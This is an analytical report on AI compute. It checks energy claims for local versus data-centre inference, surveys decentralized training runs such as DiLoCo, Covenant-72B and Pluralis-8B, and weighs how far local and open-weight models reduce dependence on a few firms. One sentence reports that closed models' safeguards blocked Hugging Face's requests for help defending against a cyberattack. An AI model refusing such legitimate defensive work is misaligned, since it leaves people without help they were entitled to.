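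The Mac's energy advantage is doubtful in practice. Two H100s have 160 GB of memory, but most of the models in the test need at least 200 GB. The assumed 5,600 W is the rated power of eight H100s. Eight could hold the models, but Leitch credits the server with only one 800-token answer every 5 seconds. The server would match the Mac at one every 2.6 seconds, which eight H100s could easily achieve by handling a few requests at once. Leitch also says the server catches up at 85–90% utilisation, but even at 100% the formula gives 7.8 Wh for the server and 5.8 Wh for the Mac.

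The point about idle power is sound, and it is clearest for a small user. Leitch puts idle power at 2.5 kW for a GPU server and 25 W for a Mac. In an office that makes 100 queries a day, the server uses about 60 kWh a day regardless of use, or 600 Wh per query. The Mac works for about four hours a day, idles for the other twenty and uses about 11 Wh per query. A shared service uses 1.6 Wh per query, because other customers use the chips between the office's queries.

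Some published measurements leave out idle time. Delavande and colleagues cut the energy of a request to Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 from 0.12 Wh to 0.0096 Wh with software that batches requests, and to 0.0011 Wh by also spacing the requests evenly, half a second apart. They describe this as a hundredfold saving, but they also report that an idle H100 draws about 120 W, which is 0.017 Wh every half second. The 0.0011 Wh figure therefore cannot include all the energy the chip used between requests. The saving from batching software alone, about 12-fold, is in line with the other measurements.

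A machine can also use more energy per token because its fast memory is too small for the model. Yang and Armour ran two models that did not fit into the GH200's fast memory, keeping 57% of one model's parameters and 91% of the other's in the slower memory next to it. Each token took 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy as they would have expected from models that fitted. A gaming card has the same problem when it uses the PC's main memory.

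Electricity is rarely the largest cost for a single buyer. Yang and Armour compared four machines producing the same output as one RTX PRO 6000 running continuously. The accelerators would cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand, and their electricity $500 to $1,700 a year.

### Would local devices save 19 TWh a year?

Energy matters more in deciding where a whole country's AI should run. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose that companies train models in large centres and ship them like software to run on computers in homes and offices. They estimate that, for a billion users each making 30 queries a day, this would cut electricity use from 21.9 to 2.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The 19 TWh saving would be large if it were real.

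Their example is a query with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, on a model the size of Model A. The next table compares their results with those calculated from their own figures for power, time and users. They report the results in mWh (thousandths of a watt-hour), but the calculation gives watt-hours.

| Hardware | Power × time | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 shared by 32 users | 21 W × 17.6 s | 3.3 | 0.10 Wh |
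| AMD MI300X shared by 10 office users | 720 W × 3.9 s | 0.078 | 0.78 Wh |
| Two RTX 4090 cards shared by 4 office users | 700 W × 5.8 s | 0.28 | 1.13 Wh |
| M4 Max, one user | 40 W × 46.9 s | 0.52 | 0.52 Wh |

The 21 W in the first row is one user's share of the H100's 700 W. Multiplying it by the time per query gives 0.10 Wh. Vinjam and Narukulla then multiply by 32, which undoes the sharing and gives the energy per query of an H100 that serves one person at a time, although no large provider runs one that way.

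The calculation treats the office machines in the opposite way, counting the sharing among ten users twice. The 3.9 seconds for the MI300X come from a speed of 380 tokens per second. Even with 4-bit parameters, the chip's memory allows no more than about 140 tokens per second for one user, so 380 must be the total for all ten. The 0.78 Wh is therefore already the energy of one query and should not be divided by ten. The same applies to the pair of gaming cards.

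Two other mistakes nearly cancel out for the Mac. Vinjam and Narukulla time the prompt as if the chip had to generate it token by token, which triples the working time. They also assume that the M4 Max generates 32 tokens per second, although they say elsewhere that its memory limits it to 10 or 11 with this model. Correcting both mistakes gives about 0.6 Wh, close to the published 0.52 Wh. Both figures assume that the Mac draws only 40 W, far less than Saad-Falcon and colleagues report.

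If a billion people each made 30 queries a day, they would make 1.1 × 10¹³ queries a year. At 0.10 Wh per query, the shared H100s would use 1.1 TWh, or about 1.9 TWh with the rest of the data centre. M4 Max machines would use 5.7 TWh for the same queries. Moving all these queries to personal computers would therefore add about 4 TWh a year, based on Vinjam and Narukulla's own inputs.

The paper's starting figure of 21.9 TWh is also inconsistent with its other figures. It works out at 2.0 Wh per query, which matches none of the hardware in the paper. The paper also estimates that about 35,000 H100s could serve the billion users. At 700 W each, they would use 0.2 TWh running all year, a hundredth of the starting figure.

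Local inference could still save energy if people used much smaller models on their phones than they now use in the cloud. Vinjam and Narukulla's other arguments for it, that data stays in the building and that a provider's outage does not stop work, don't depend on the energy figures.

### A checklist for energy claims

- Look for joules or watt-hours per answer. If a claim gives only watts, multiply by the time an answer takes.
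- Check that both sides run the same model with the same reasoning setting. If the local side runs a smaller one, ask what that model would use in a data centre.
- Find out how many requests shared the data-centre chip. A test with one request at a time can overstate the energy of a busy service by a factor of 3 to 20.
- See whether a speed is for one user or for all users together, and divide the energy among users only once. A speed above the memory-bandwidth ceiling for one user is probably a total.
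- Ask how many hours a day the machine works and what it draws in the remaining hours. For an organisation's own server, this can outweigh everything else.
- Compare what the meters covered. Accelerator readings from a data centre need multiplying by roughly 1.4 to 2. A reading of only the GPU part of a desktop chip may also be far too low: the whole GB10 package used 1.7 times as much.
- Note the length of the prompts and answers, since long prompts with short answers make batching look less useful than it is for chat.
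- Separate metered results from estimates that rest on a manufacturer's rated power.
- Recalculate the total in a second way. The number of chips × the power of each × 8,760 hours should come close to the number of queries × the energy per query.

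## Judging whether training can be split across distant sites

Inference moves easily to small machines because each request is independent. During training, all the machines change the same parameters and must keep their copies in sync. Whether distant sites can share the work depends on how often they exchange changes and how much data they send each time.

### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

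In the usual method, called data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. A training step has three parts:

1. Each group processes its own share of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter.
2. The groups send one another their gradients and average them.
3. Every group applies the averaged correction, so that all the copies are identical again.

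Each training step can't begin until the sites have finished exchanging updates from the previous one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates about 235,000 such updates for DeepSeek-V3, so a few hundred thousand per run is closer than the billions given in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

At 16 bits per number, Model A's gradient takes up 140 GB. The links between H100s in one server carry 450 GB/s in each direction, so sending the gradient takes about 0.3 seconds. An internet line of 1 Gbit/s carries 0.125 GB/s and takes about 19 minutes. Over a run of 150,000 steps, the total is 13 hours on the fast link and more than five years on the internet line. Combining the gradients adds to these times, since a common method moves roughly twice the gradient's size over each participant's connection, as Avraham,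 Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora*.

Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse because communication grows with the total number of parameters, while arithmetic grows only with the number of active ones. Sending Model B's 2,000 GB gradient over the same line takes 4.4 hours, yet the model does less than half as much arithmetic per token as Model A. For the same number of tokens per step, Model B needs about 31 times as much communication per arithmetic operation as Model A.

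### Many local steps, then one exchange

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a method that lets sites work alone for long periods. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for Distributed Low-Communication), describe it as two nested loops:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters and has its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for several hundred steps and updates only its own copy.
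3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones, and the sites average these differences.
4. An outer correction treats the average as one large gradient. It moves the shared parameters in that direction and also carries on part of the movement from earlier rounds, which is called momentum. All sites then start the next round from the result.

With an exchange every 500 steps, the 150,000-step run needs only 300 exchanges, which take about four days over the 1 Gbit/s line instead of more than five years. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 minutes for 30 steps, or 40 seconds per step, with a model of nearly the same size. At that pace, 500 steps take 5.6 hours, so a 19-minute exchange adds less than 6% to the running time.

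Exchanging so rarely did little harm to quality in the original tests. Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters at eight simulated sites and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. But the largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters.

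The method also suits a few large sites better than many small ones. When Douillard and colleagues used 64 sites instead of eight, they used eight times as much data and computing, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. From later tests, Epoch AI concludes that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing by a third. By simple extrapolation, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much computing to reach the same quality.

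Newer methods also shrink each exchange. Sites can send 4-bit numbers, or only the largest changes, and save the remainder for a later round. They can also send the model piece by piece while the chips keep working. Epoch AI estimates that combining these techniques with DiLoCo reduces the necessary bandwidth about 100-fold.

### One company linking its own campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that split a training run across several of their own data centres from communities that train models together over the internet. Both approaches spread the machines across different sites, but only community training changes who owns them.

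A company that lays its own fibre may not need low-communication methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 10 GW run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of cable. The sites train a model with 72 trillion parameters and exchange gradients after every step. With links of 6 million Gbit/s, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for the computation in each step. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

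Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Power is the main reason to go further. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system will need 9 GW in 2030 if past trends continue, and they expect this to push companies to use several sites. But Epoch AI thinks companies will prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power, because long links cause more faults and require more engineering work and permits.

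Google has also tried a low-communication method between its own regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training. Test models trained with the method averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

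Google's other motive is reliability. In ordinary training, one faulty chip can stop all the others. In the new system, each group of chips keeps training by itself, and a central program merges updates from whichever groups are working. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulates how much of the chips' time goes into useful work if each chip fails once a year.

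| Chips | Ordinary training, full stop at each fault | Ordinary training, faulty part removed | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The 88% is more fairly compared with 58% than with the 27% Douillard uses, because Google already has software that removes the faulty part. The simulation's failure rate is also pessimistic. According to Avraham and colleagues, Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 208,000 do in the simulation, and ordinary training would spend 80% to 88% of its time on useful work. Faults are therefore a reason to divide very large systems into groups, but those groups can be in the same building.

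### Runs that pool different owners' machines

The next table lists the main training runs over the internet. The last row shows an open project with donated GPUs for comparison. Operation counts use the standard estimate of six per active parameter per token, except for Pluralis-8B, where the developers measured the count. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware per participant | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
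|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 8 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | No figure | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | One GPU with at least 24 GB | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.006% |
| Marin (2026, donated GPUs) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | Not pooled | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |

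The Marin figures come from Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). By those figures, one foundation's gift paid for about five times as much computing as the largest of the internet runs used.

0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant-72B's record and cites its own 107-billion-parameter model, which it trained with China Mobile in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of a training run's scale, since a large model trained on few tokens takes little computing. The company has begun retraining the model in public and promises to release the parameters and test results, which will allow a proper comparison.

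#### Covenant-72B

Anyone with the right hardware could join this run. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the run. A program tested whether a participant's update improved the model's predictions, and a blockchain system paid participants for useful work.

The model averages 69.6% on seven standard tests. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one place on somewhat more text, averages 69.3%, and Llama 2 70B, trained on nearly twice as much text, averages 71.3%. The two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, did much worse, at 57.7% and 49.0%. The comparison is rough because the training data differed, but dispersed training evidently did little harm to quality at this size. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is far from the current frontier.

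Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. The 70 seconds doesn't fit the connection speeds they assume. After 146-fold compression, each update is still about 2 GB. Sending one at 110 Mbit/s takes over two minutes, and fetching 19 others at 500 Mbit/s takes another ten. Participants probably had faster connections, perhaps one connection of the stated speed per GPU. At the stated speeds, the chips would have been busy a little over 60% of the time, which wastes much of their capacity but is still workable.

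#### Pluralis-8B

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed a data-centre server to hold the whole model. The company Pluralis Research avoided this by dividing its model into seven consecutive stages, so each participant holds only one. Text passes through one machine per stage, and the corrections travel back along the same path.

Without compression, machines would have to send 671 megabits from one stage to the next for a single text of 4,096 tokens, which would take more than three seconds on a 200 Mbit/s line. Pluralis designed the model so that machines need to send only a hundredth of that. Machines that hold the same stage average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background. For each unit of arithmetic capacity, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster. Its prediction error stayed slightly above that of a reference run at a single site. The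 reference run used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show how compression affected the error.

Over 40 days, 330 machines from outside contributors took part, at most 60 at a time. Of these, 22% had a data-centre card and half had 504 GB or more of main memory, so they were not all home computers. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four machines in each of the others, 44 in all. If those machines were all of the same type, the company supplied more than half of the arithmetic capacity. The run shows that consumer GPUs can do useful training work, but it relied heavily on its organiser.

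### Training blocks separately

Pluralis's stages still have to wait for one another, because the correction to an early layer depends on every later layer. BlockTrain, which Spheroid Labs presented in June 2026, removes that dependence by giving each block of layers its own training task.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a way to train a model in separate blocks. The method takes the correct next piece of text in numerical form and adds random noise. Each block receives the preceding text and the noisy version, and learns to recover the correct version. Each block trains on a different amount of noise. A participant therefore needs memory for only one block and can train it without signals from the rest. When the finished model runs, it starts from pure noise, and the blocks remove the noise one after another to produce the next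 piece of text.

The tests so far are tiny. The main model has three blocks and about 40 million parameters, and it learned to predict single bytes of Wikipedia text. Trained on one GPU, it had a prediction error of 1.359, close to the roughly 1.32 of a model trained in the ordinary way. With six GPUs in one machine, each training one block, the error was 1.385. The largest test over the public internet connected three computers for 12 short rounds and ended with an error of 1.811. These computers had data-centre GPUs, so the claim that consumer hardware is enough is based on each block needing only a few gigabytes of memory.

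Two larger numbers in the paper are easy to misread. The model with 75.8 billion parameters was never trained; its parameters were random, and it was used to test inference speed. Toth and Oprisa also write that a block needs about 500 times less memory for its training state than the full model (0.198 GiB compared with 100.54 GiB). Three blocks of that size add up to only 0.6 GiB, so the 100.54 GiB figure can't describe the model they trained.

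Late updates are another weakness. In simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time. BlockTrain is an interesting way around the memory limit, but its main test used a model smaller than the smallest one in the 2023 DiLoCo paper. It is not yet known whether separate exercises still work for a model with billions of parameters.

### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

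After learning from text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, and each attempt is independent of the others.

The traffic is also lighter. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB of text, while a gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is 64 GB. Participants need new parameters from time to time, and downloading 64 GB takes about nine minutes at 1 Gbit/s. They can keep working during the download because, according to Epoch AI, attempts from a model two to five steps out of date are still useful.

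The company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 on more than 800 machines, starting from QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the parameters, so about 80% of the work could run on scattered machines that only had to perform inference. But the project depended on another developer's model, and Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster.

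### Which limit binds at which scale

A company with several campuses and good links between them can split training across those sites. Whether pooled machines can do the same depends on the size of the model and of the training run.

**Memory** is the first obstacle for small owners. A common training set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores gradients and running averages as well as the parameters, so a 24 GB card can train a complete model of only about 1.5 billion parameters. Every site that holds a full copy needs 1.1 TB (14 H100s) for Model A or 16 TB (200 H100s) for Model B. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) also finds that methods based on full copies need servers such as those with eight H100s. Splitting the model across participants removes this limit but makes them depend on one another's connections.

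**Link speed** rules out ordinary training over the internet for models of more than about a billion parameters. Epoch AI calculates that even a 600-million-parameter model needs ten minutes for each exchange of updates at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. Exchanging updates less often and compressing them has raised this limit beyond 70 billion parameters. When different machines run different stages of a model, delay matters more than bandwidth. In the Pluralis run, contributors' machines typically waited 139 milliseconds for data and computed for 276 milliseconds, but fast GPUs on slow connections waited longer than they computed. Waiting should take up a smaller share of the time for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic.

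**Reliability** matters both in networks of contributed machines and in the largest company systems. Pluralis recorded 607 departures, which means a contributor's machine stayed three or four days on average. The software had to work around these constant losses. In company systems, faults become a serious limit at several hundred thousand chips.

The internet runs are a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's because their organisers have far fewer chips, not because of any of these limits. Epoch AI found that such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but doubts that they will catch up this decade. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much computing as Consilience did the year before, which supports that doubt.

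Volunteers alone are unlikely to close the gap. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have done about 4% of Grok 4's training in 100 days. Payment could attract more machines, as it has in Bitcoin mining, where miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the same sum spent on AI hardware could train a model using six times as much computing as Grok 4. If that hardware were spread across many small sites, rules that apply only to large sites would not cover it.

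## Judging whether local chips reduce dependence on a few firms

Moving computers to more sites and more owners does not always weaken the companies that supply them. Four questions help in judging any design:

1. Who owns the machine?
2. Who can make its chips and memory?
3. Who made the model?
4. Who can withdraw the model?

| System | Owner | Chips and memory | Model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
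| Cloud GPU rack (Nvidia NVL72) | A cloud company | Nvidia's design, TSMC's factories, HBM from three makers | Any developer's, open or closed | The cloud company, and the developer if the model is closed |
| SRAM rack (Nvidia Groq 3 LPX) | Usually a cloud company | Nvidia's design, Samsung's factories; no HBM except in the GPUs beside it | Any that the operator has prepared for it | The same companies |
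| Shared-memory desktop | The user | Apple's, Nvidia's or AMD's design, TSMC's factories, DRAM mostly from the same three makers | An open-weight developer's | No one, once the user has a copy |
| Hard-wired card (Taalas HC1) | Whoever buys the card | A design that AMD now owns, TSMC's factories, no separate memory | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, permanently | No one, but the owner cannot replace it either |

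The main differences between the desktop and the cloud rack are who owns the machine and who can withdraw the model. Both rely on largely the same suppliers, and two of the three companies that design such desktops also design the racks.

Providers regularly withdraw models. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives the example of two Claude models that Anthropic retired, which forced every application built on them to switch models or stop working. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model has no such deadline. A provider can also refuse a particular request. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes a cyberattack on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model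 from the Chinese company Zhipu.

The "no one" in the last column has limits. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Under such a ban, a company would still have the files on its computers but could not legally use them. Developers can also stop releasing new versions. According to @IT, Meta released its Llama models openly but kept the newer Muse Spark closed, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model while leaving the small one free.

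### How far local models trail

A private copy of a model gives its owner little independence if the model is too weak for the work. Several groups have used different methods to estimate how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

Epoch AI looked in 2025 at models that fit on one top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090. In 2026 it compared the best open-weight models of any size with the best closed ones on its own index of test results. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How far behind are open models?* separates nine public tests from eight with secret questions. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, which advocates open models, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

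| Estimate | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Best on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight, any size | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight, any size | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
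| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The measured lag depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

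Measuring a lag in months can make the difference in ability look small. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Models that can run on a single device are further behind. In February 2026, the hosted version of a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. The model would fit on a gaming card at 4 bits. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April 2025, ten months earlier. The 2025 estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag therefore still looked about right, though the Qwen score has a wide margin of error.

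Local models have nevertheless improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run at a usable speed on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the top score rose from 10 in May 2024 (Llama 3 70B) to 47 in May 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash). The laptop's maximum memory stayed the same and its bandwidth rose by only about half, so nearly all the gain came from better models. Mixture-of-experts designs helped most in 2025, when GPT-OSS 120B raised the top score from 14 to 33.

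The article gives this as a doubling every 10.7 months and predicts a score of about 75 by May 2027. That rate would give 102, so the forecast isn't a reliable guide to how well a laptop will score next year.

### Why small models can look better on tests than in use

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Epoch AI considers this more likely with small open models and warns that their real lag may be longer than measured. The longer lag on secret tests fits that explanation, although those tests may also cover different skills.

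In Epoch AI's 2025 tables, how far an open model lags behind closed models depends on the measure. GPT-OSS 20B, released in August 2025, scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis index. The first closed model in the tables to beat that score was OpenAI's o1, released eight months earlier. On LMArena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, the first closed model to beat GPT-OSS 20B was GPT-4o, released almost 15 months earlier. Google's Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, was further behind on the index (ten months) than on LMArena (less than five).

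The version people run at home is also often weaker than the one tested. The laptop scores come from hosted models at full precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the loss at 1 to 3 points for ordinary models at 4 bits, and somewhat more for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose 284 billion parameters are compressed to 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits each. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes 15 GB at 4 bits, so it may well have been the better choice.

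Changing the tests in an index can change scores a great deal. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that by late November 2026, Qwen3.6 27B's successor scored 20 on a newer version of the same index. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 65. The successor is very unlikely to be worse than Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46 on the older version, so the drop must come mainly from the new tests. One of them measures how often a model invents facts, which is hard for small models because they have fewer parameters for storing knowledge.

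The same index is also an uncertain guide to large open-weight models. Tom's Hardware puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 points behind the leader, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the gap at 11 to 12 points.

Daily use also depends on the software around the model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on tests they chose. They still prefer Fable for their work, partly because Anthropic's software for running agents is better.

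### The strongest open models have outgrown the desk

Kimi K2.5 was about the size of Model B, so a desktop with 512 GB could just hold it at 4 bits. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, three times as much. By the capacity formula, it needs four such desktops, 17 RTX Pro 6000 cards or six of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, not counting memory for conversations. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at 4 bits, so it doesn't fit on one of these desktops either.

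Tom's Hardware reports that vLLM's developers call for at least eight GB300s to run K3, and that Mozilla's serving configuration lists 64 or more accelerators, which is for serving many users economically. Even eight GB300s are out of reach for most offices, and Mozilla's report describes K3 as open but not runnable by most people who have it.

The four-month lag therefore applies to people who can use a data centre. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server was 10 points behind the leading closed model, and the best on one GPU was 23 points behind. Most users of the largest open-weight models rent them from hosting companies. One host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Renting gives customers some independence because they can take the same model to another host, but the computing stays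 in data centres.

Agents add to the demand for large, fast systems. On a MacBook, generation slows by 30% to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes the larger mixture-of-experts models as marginal past 64,000. The median coding-agent request in Xie and colleagues' sample was longer still, at 96,300 tokens. Reading a prompt that long with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, takes about 2,500 trillion operations, or at least two minutes on an M4 Max. The laptop can then keep the result and read only new text, but its output is also slow. An agent that writes 500,000 tokens during a task needs almost three hours at 50 tokens per second, compared with about two minutes at the speed expected of Cerebras' CS-4. The slower speed is fine for a job that can run overnight, but a programmer waiting for the result will probably pay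 for the faster one.

Whether the lag matters depends on the work. RedMonk argues that a model only has to be good enough for its purpose. It takes the leading closed models of November 2025 as one possible threshold, and estimates that open-weight models reached it between April and July 2026. Many ordinary questions need less than that, as the Intelligence per Watt study found with models that run on a single device. For such work, the owner of a local model doesn't depend on a model provider. But Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A company that competes on those tasks still depends on the few frontier developers.

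### Shared factories and memory

TSMC makes Apple's processors, the HC1 and nearly all the leading data-centre chips, so an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would disrupt both local and shared computing.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM and most ordinary DRAM. Local machines increase dependence on these companies because they need far more memory per person than shared systems do.

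SRAM and hard-wired chips could reduce this dependence because they need no HBM. Samsung, not TSMC, makes Nvidia's Groq chips. The HC1 uses an older process, and more than one company can make chips of that generation. But moving a finished design to another company's factory takes a lot of new engineering, so an owner gains little protection from a sudden interruption in supply. The LPX racks work alongside GPUs, which still require both TSMC and HBM.

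China is building a separate supply chain around Huawei's Ascend chips. AI Central reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, without Nvidia GPUs. The forthcoming Ascend 950DT has 144 GB of memory, so four could hold Model B. Nvidia's Rubin has about 5.5 times the 950DT's memory bandwidth and 25 times its arithmetic speed at 4 bits, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. Because the gap is smaller in bandwidth, which decode mainly depends on, the Chinese chip is a better substitute for running models than for training them. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced accelerators, so one successful training run did not end its need for foreign chips.

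### Nvidia's Groq licence and AMD's purchase of Taalas

Groq and Taalas designed chips that could have competed with GPUs for inference. Their technology is now part of the product plans of the two leading GPU companies.

Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's technology, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. It presented the Groq 3 chip the following March, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Groq still exists as a company because the deal was a licence rather than a purchase, but the newest version of its design is an Nvidia product, sold as an addition to Nvidia's own GPU racks.

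AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas, and completed the purchase on 17 November (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). The price is up to about $2.9 billion in cash and shares. As much as $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions, which suggests that AMD also regards the technology as unproven. AMD wants Taalas's chips to work with its Instinct GPUs, Epyc processors and Helios racks, and to let customers program them through its ROCm software. A customer who chooses the chips for their speed would then have reasons to buy the rest of the system from AMD.

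AMD has made several such deals. In 2025 it hired the team behind Untether AI, another Toronto company, which had promoted its inference chips as faster and more energy-efficient than rivals' chips (*US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (2026)). According to SiliconANGLE, Taalas is AMD's third AI acquisition in nine months, after MK1, which works on inference, and Mext, which works on memory.

#### The case for the deals

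A small company may have a good design but lack the money to produce it, the software to make it useful and the customers. Ljubisa Bajic of Taalas expects AMD to provide "scale, engineering resources and global reach". The Groq deal offers some support for this view. Nvidia presented its version of Groq's chip three months after the agreement and had LPX racks in full production by August 2026. Three months is too short to design a new chip, so much of the design work must already have been done. Nvidia could quickly add manufacturing, integration and sales.

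High acquisition prices can also encourage new competitors. Taalas had raised about $220 million before AMD agreed to pay up to 13 times that amount, according to Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026). Fifth Quarter Ventures, one of Taalas's investors, intends to back more founders like these. Bajic had already helped found Tenstorrent, an AI chip company now valued at $6.2 billion.

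AMD's purchase may even increase competition at the top of the market, because AMD is much smaller than Nvidia in AI chips. Nvidia's licence is harder to defend as good for competition, because it adds a rival approach to the market leader's range.

#### What the deals do to local computing

Neither deal ended an established line of local devices, but an independent Taalas might eventually have sold its air-cooled servers to companies that did not want GPU racks. AMD has less reason to do so because it earns money from the GPUs those servers would replace.

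Cerebras, Tenstorrent and Axelera are still separate companies, so large firms have not absorbed every alternative chipmaker. But Cerebras depends heavily on its contract with OpenAI and uses AMD's GPUs for part of its own service, which means it still relies on large firms.

AMD's first products with Taalas technology will provide better evidence. If AMD sells the cards separately, for ordinary servers and with a choice of open-weight models, the purchase will have spread the technology further than Taalas could have alone. If the cards come only inside Helios racks, the purchase will have given customers another reason to buy a large system from AMD.

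### Dependence on the makers of open models

Open-weight models reduce dependence on American providers of closed models but can create dependence on a few Chinese developers. Technically's *What's going on with open weight models* cites data showing that 70% of the developers who adapted an existing model between late 2023 and March 2026 started from Alibaba's Qwen. @IT reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, Chinese models' share of companies' token use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

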